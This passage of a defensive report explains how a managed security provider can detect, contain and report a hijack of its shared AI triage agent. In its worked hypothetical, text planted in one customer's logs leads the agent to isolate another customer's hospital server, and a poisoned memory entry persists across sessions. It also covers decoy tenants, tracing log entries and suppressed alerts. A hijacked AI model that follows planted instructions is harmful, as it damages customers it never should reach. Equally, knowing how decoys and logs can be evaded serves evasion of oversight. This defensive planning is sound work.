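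Any contact with a decoy tenant is also a warning, because no real case involves one, but the warning may come late. If 20 of 2,000 tenants are decoys, an agent working through the full list in random order would reach its first decoy at about the 95th tenant on average. The ConnectWise sign-ins followed a fixed order, so it makes sense to give some decoys names that sort near the top of the list. Some should also look like hospitals, since an attacker may target hospitals first.

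None of these signs would reveal a shared rule that makes sensors ignore an attacker's program, because the agents then do less than usual. To detect such a rule, the provider can run a harmless imitation attack in a decoy tenant every hour and check that an alert appears and an agent escalates it. This catches only the kinds of suppression that the imitation attacks test.

### What the log has to record

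If a log records only the credential, its entry for the hospital's outage might show only that the provider's agent account isolated the records server at 02:14. Hundreds of runs may use that account, so the entry would not link the outage to the dental practice. An investigator might instead suspect a stolen password or a mistake in one of the hospital's own cases. Even separate credentials can mislead investigators if one run can pick up another's, as happened in Baig and colleagues' hotel experiment.

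OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, recommends recording at least who started the work, the agent's identity and task, the action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. A provider with many customers needs further details to trace damage from one customer to another.

| Record for every tool call | What an investigator can learn from it |
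|---|---|
| Run number, issued by the software that started the run | What else the same run did |
| Case, and the customer whose alert opened it | Where the planted text probably entered |
| Customer and machine affected | Who needs help |
| Source of each argument: the event, the field and the event's owner | Whether the value came from text an attacker could write |
| References to everything the model read | Which other runs read the same text |
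| Model and version of its instructions | Whether an upgrade or fallback changed its behaviour |
| Approval, and what the approver saw | Whether the attack also misled a person |
| State before and after the action | How to reverse it |

The most useful log entry is probably the source of each argument in a tool call. Suppose the isolation call names the hospital's records server, and the only place that name appears in the run's input is the username of a failed login at the dental practice. From that entry, an investigator can see both that the agent was hijacked and where the attack came from. Ordinary software should find the source by searching the run's input for the value, because the attacker's text may also influence the model's explanation of why it made the call. If the value appears in several places, the log should list them all.

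The tool server should write these records to storage that the agent can't alter. The records should include refused calls, since a refused attempt to reach the hospital is a warning without any damage.

OpenAI advises keeping references and details of decisions instead of copying all the content, because stored prompts can create privacy obligations. At a managed security provider, a central archive of model inputs would also put every customer's logs back in one place, so the provider should store each run's input in that customer's tenant and keep only references centrally. It also needs to keep the inputs long enough, because if a poisoned memory entry takes effect after three weeks and the provider deletes inputs after one, nobody will be able to trace the entry to its origin.

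### The order of stopping

The provider should first freeze changes to shared objects, since one bad blocklist entry can reach every customer at once. The freeze has to cover new proposals, changes partway through release, and automatic renewals of old blocks. Analysts need a separate way to remove bad entries and add urgent blocks during the freeze.

They should then stop the agent's runs and revoke its credentials. OpenAI treats these as separate operations, because ending a task may leave another service with a valid token, and revoking a credential does not stop work already in progress. Even if the issuing service stops issuing credentials immediately, one it has just issued with a 15-minute lifetime will keep working until it expires, unless the tool server checks a list of revoked credentials on every call. If that credential covers all customers, an agent that harms 20 customers a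 minute could harm 300 in that time.

The next step is to clear shared memory. McKerchar compares a poisoned memory entry to a back door that loads in every session, and advises treating every write to memory as a security event. If the provider restarts its agents with the entry still in place, the hijack may resume. Staff should disconnect the memory and save a copy as evidence before they remove anything.

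Some systems rewrite what they store, so tracing entries is more reliable than searching for the planted wording. The provider lists every run that read the planted text, every entry those runs wrote, every later run that read one of those entries, and so on until the list stops growing. Suppose six runs read the text and wrote four entries, and 90 later runs read one of those entries and wrote 30 more. If no other run read any of these entries, the provider has to remove 34 entries and recheck 96 runs. Without records of what each run read, it would have to restore a copy of the memory from before the text arrived and lose everything the system had learned since.

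Analysts can start reversing the agent's actions as soon as its credentials stop working, beginning with the hospital. If they reconnected the hospital's server earlier, the agent might isolate it again. They shouldn't reverse everything at once, because some of the agent's actions were probably right. For example, if a machine isolated at the law firm has malware on it, releasing every machine isolated that night would help the attacker. Analysts can use the source of each argument to safely prioritise reversing actions whose targets came from planted text, and check the rest individually. Some harm can't be undone, for example if the dental practice's attacker has read the hospital's logs.

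Before restarting the agents, the provider has to search every customer's telemetry for the same planted text. The attacker may have sent it to hundreds of customers, and the restarted agents would read it again. More than one attacker might be involved. McKerchar cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025.

The provider should use an ordinary text search to find copies of the planted text, since a language model reading the results could be hijacked too. An exact search won't find reworded copies, so staff should also look for the address the text came from, the names of the machines it mentioned, and unusually long values in the same field. The agents can then restart in decoy tenants that contain the planted text, before returning to real customers in small groups.

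### Defending customers while the agent is off

Switching off the agent also removes protection from customers the attacker never touched. Based on the volume Arctic Wolf reports, its agents close roughly 700 cases an hour on their own. If an analyst needed ten minutes per case, replacing the agents would take about 120 extra analysts on duty at all times, more than most providers could keep in reserve.

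A short shutdown is still usually worth it if the agent can reach many customers. Suppose a provider with 2,000 customers sees five real break-ins a day that need fast containment. On average, fewer than one would occur during a two-hour shutdown, while a hijacked agent with a credential that works for every customer could reach all 2,000 in that time. A week-long shutdown would cover about 35 break-ins, and perhaps more if attackers heard about it. So it makes sense to stop the agent quickly and then restore the service in parts.

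If any contact with a decoy shuts down the whole service, an attacker could deliberately trigger the shutdown with one successful injection and leave every customer less defended. The automatic response should therefore be narrow. It can stop the run involved, freeze shared changes and hold similar actions for an analyst, while a person decides whether to stop anything else. OpenAI likewise recommends revoking the narrowest affected authority.

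How much to stop depends on where the planted text has gone. McKerchar separates text confined to one session, which disappears when the session ends, from text that has entered memory or reached other agents. If the log shows that a run stored nothing, sent nothing to other agents or analysts and made no shared changes, ending that run and reversing its actions may be enough. Responders still need to search other customers' telemetry, because the same text may have reached other runs directly.

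Short of a full shutdown, the provider can let agents keep reading telemetry and raising cases but take away their response tools and their permission to close alerts. A hijacked agent could then waste analysts' time but couldn't close the alert on a real attack. The analysts would get many more cases and would have to start with the most severe. Fixed playbooks that use no language model to contain known threats can also keep running, as long as none of them takes its target from text an attacker could write.

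Before an incident, the provider needs to have analysts ready to take over the agents' work. Analysts need their own accounts, which must keep working after the agent's credentials are revoked. They also need an agreed order for helping customers, and access to each customer's contacts and list of critical machines even if the platform is down. The provider should have enough people on call to cover a long interruption, since ConnectWise's suspension lasted 11 days. It can test the plan by taking the agents off some customers' cases for two hours on a quiet afternoon and measuring the backlog.

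### What to agree before an incident

The contract and operating procedures should name who may switch off the agent. Any analyst on duty should be able to pause it alone, because waiting for a manager could harm hundreds of customers. Restarting it can require two people. Each customer should also be able to remove the agent from its own systems without asking the provider. This works well only if the agent and the analysts have separate access. Otherwise, a hospital that removes the agent also locks out the analysts who could reconnect its server.

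The customer and the provider also have to decide which actions need consent. A hospital might approve isolating ordinary laptops in advance but require a telephone call before anyone isolates the server that holds patient records. The agreement should cover what happens if nobody answers within, say, ten minutes. The hospital should choose for each machine whether the provider then waits or isolates it, because the safer option depends on the machine.

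McKerchar recommends tying each approval to one specific request, for example with a unique code in a chat message, so an agent can't reuse an earlier approval. He also says changes to the agent's own tools or permissions need a person's approval. A customer could reasonably ask to be told about such changes, especially if they would give the agent a command line.

When a provider suspends automated response, even customers who have suffered no damage need to know quickly that they have less protection. The provider might promise to tell every customer within an hour of the suspension, and to explain the cause to unaffected customers within a day. Because one of the customers may be the attacker, the first message should describe the remaining protection in general terms, without quoting the planted text or explaining how the provider noticed it.

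Customers may not believe a provider's warning. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 UK adults in which 46% had questioned whether a message was genuine. The survey comes from Exclaimer, which sells email services, but genuine and fraudulent warnings can be hard to tell apart because both may ask people to change their passwords. An attacker could also send a false notice telling customers to remove the provider's access. Providers and customers should agree in advance on a telephone number or website where customers can check whether a notice is genuine.

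### Telling the hospital without exposing the dental practice

The hospital needs to know which machines and accounts the agent affected, when, whether anyone read the hospital's data, what the provider has reversed, and what the hospital should check itself. The notice can explain that the cause was text planted in another customer's logs. It should leave out the dental practice's name, sector, town and computer names, as well as the original log entry, which might contain the name of a patient or employee. The attacker's internet address is useful to the hospital, and the provider can share it if the practice's contract allows sharing attack indicators.

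Removing the customer's name from the notice may not hide who the customer is if the provider has few customers. Before sending the notice, the provider could ask an employee who did not work on the case to guess which customer the incident came from.

The task is harder if the hospital's logs ended up in the dental practice's case notes. The severity of the leak depends on who received the logs, and here the provider should assume that the attacker did. The contract could let the provider name the practice to the hospital in confidence when this happens. The provider also needs to notify the practice separately, because the practice has an intruder in its systems.

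### Evidence a customer or auditor should ask to see

Because the provider's platform holds other customers' data, customers can't search it freely, but they can ask for records of their own cases and of decoy tenants.

| Ask to see | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The credential from a recent run | It names one customer and expires soon |
| The full record of one response action | Someone outside the team can trace each argument to its source |
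| The latest decoy test | It includes direct calls to the tool server and a control run that finds the decoy's own data |
| A list of shared objects | It shows who or what can change each one, and how many customers a change affects |
| The last shutdown drill | It gives the time until the last credential stopped working, as well as the time until someone pressed the button |
| The last reversal drill | Staff restored the earlier state and kept the correct actions |
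| The staffing plan for manual cover | It gives the expected number of cases an hour and the number of analysts who can handle them |
| A sample notice to customers | It gives the affected customer enough detail without identifying the source |

A provider that offers only its model's score on a prompt-injection benchmark has not answered any of these requests. The strongest evidence would be a drill that the customer chooses, such as planting, in one decoy customer's logs, an instruction to isolate a machine at another decoy customer.

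### Legal duties in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large managed security providers. After becoming aware of a significant incident, a provider has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due a month after that notification. Where appropriate, the provider must also tell customers without undue delay about significant incidents that are likely to affect its service. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, so the authority and the penalties differ between countries.

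An implementing regulation from October 2024 applies directly and defines a significant incident for these providers. An incident is significant if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of the service's EU users or over a million of them, whichever is fewer. A suspected malicious compromise of data connected with the service also counts. A provider that switches off its agents to stop a hijack might therefore have to report the shutdown itself, unless staff can keep the service running manually. The European Commission has since proposed amendments to the directive, so a provider should check the current text.

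Data-protection law adds separate reporting duties if the agent exposes personal data. A provider that processes the data on a hospital's behalf must tell the hospital without undue delay, and the hospital then generally has 72 hours to tell its regulator.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would introduce comparable cybersecurity duties for managed service providers in the United Kingdom, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. According to Business Quarter, the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December. Many of the details will come later, in secondary legislation.

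The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) says the Bill would cover medium and large companies that connect to customers' systems to manage them on an ongoing basis. It lists security operations centres as an example. Overseas companies serving UK customers would also be covered and would have to appoint a UK representative. Small providers would be exempt unless the authorities designated them as critical suppliers.

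These providers would have 24 hours to send a first notice to their regulator, the Information Commission, and 72 hours to send a full report, according to the UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025). They would then have to identify the customers the incident had probably harmed and tell each one what happened and why the provider thinks that customer is affected. The duty to tell customers would begin only after the full report, which could come three days after discovery. A hijacked agent can do all its damage in minutes, so the provider's contract with its customers should promise a much earlier warning. The contract also has to cover notice to customers who suffered no harm, because the duty doesn't extend to them.

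The hospital may have its own reporting deadline. In the government's example, an NHS trust hit by a major cyber attack must notify the health department and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) within 24 hours. Its full report must include whether an incident at another regulated organisation was the cause, if known. The trust would need the provider's help to determine that.

The Bill would also require reports of some attacks that have not yet disrupted anything, such as an intrusion that puts the attacker in a position to cause serious harm. A poisoned memory entry that no agent has used yet might qualify, but that depends on thresholds the government has not set.

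These two papers date from November 2025, and the Bill has changed since. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that the government broadened the test for reportable incidents by widening the data that providers must consider. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October, which is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. The amendment will need further legislation and consultation with industry. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), also announced a specialist government capability for responding to major incidents involving AI agents. Providers might eventually be able to call on this capability, but including it in a response plan now would be unwise.

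### Official guidance

In May 2022, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint advice for managed service providers and their customers. The agencies tell providers not to reuse administrator credentials across customers and recommend keeping the most important logs for at least six months. They also recommend contracts that require providers to report confirmed or suspected incidents in their own systems. The advice on credentials applies just as well to an agent, although the agencies wrote it with human administrators and ordinary software in mind.

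The newer guidance on AI agents is more general. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that the NCSC and its counterparts in several countries, including Australia and Canada, have jointly urged caution in adopting agentic AI services. The NCSC then issued interim guidance of its own in August 2026. Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that this guidance calls for sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls.

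Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, adds that the NCSC guidance calls for a kill switch and a separate identity for each agent, and warns against relying on a model's built-in safety features. Separate identities are a good rule for a company that runs agents only for itself, but they aren't enough for a managed security provider, because a single triage agent with one identity could still reach every customer.

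### Liability and insurance

A customer's contract usually limits how much the provider must pay for damage, often to a sum based on the annual fee. These limits are much less reassuring when many customers claim at once. Suppose each of 2,000 customers pays £30,000 a year and can claim up to that amount, and the provider's insurance pays at most £10 million in total. If a hijacked agent harms 600 customers and each claims the maximum, the claims come to £18 million, and the insurance covers less than £17,000 per customer. If a bad blocklist entry harms all 2,000, the insurance covers £5,000 per customer. The provider would have to pay the rest itself, and might not be able to.

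A customer should ask for the total limit of the provider's insurance as well as the limit in its own contract. It should also ask whether the policy treats claims with a common cause as one claim, since a lower limit may then apply. The policy's definition of an attack also matters, because some policies may cover only "unauthorised access", and an insurer could argue that a hijacked agent used access the customer had authorised.

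The British government plans to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, according to *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026). The plan takes up one bullet point in a 166-page budget document and is mainly about insecure technology products, so it is unclear whether any resulting change would affect a security service whose agent followed planted instructions.

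An insurer can normally spread its risk by covering many security providers, because a break-in at one doesn't usually cause a break-in at another. But if the providers' agents all run on the same model, a planted text that hijacks one provider's agent may also hijack the others, and the insurer could receive claims from all of them in the same week.
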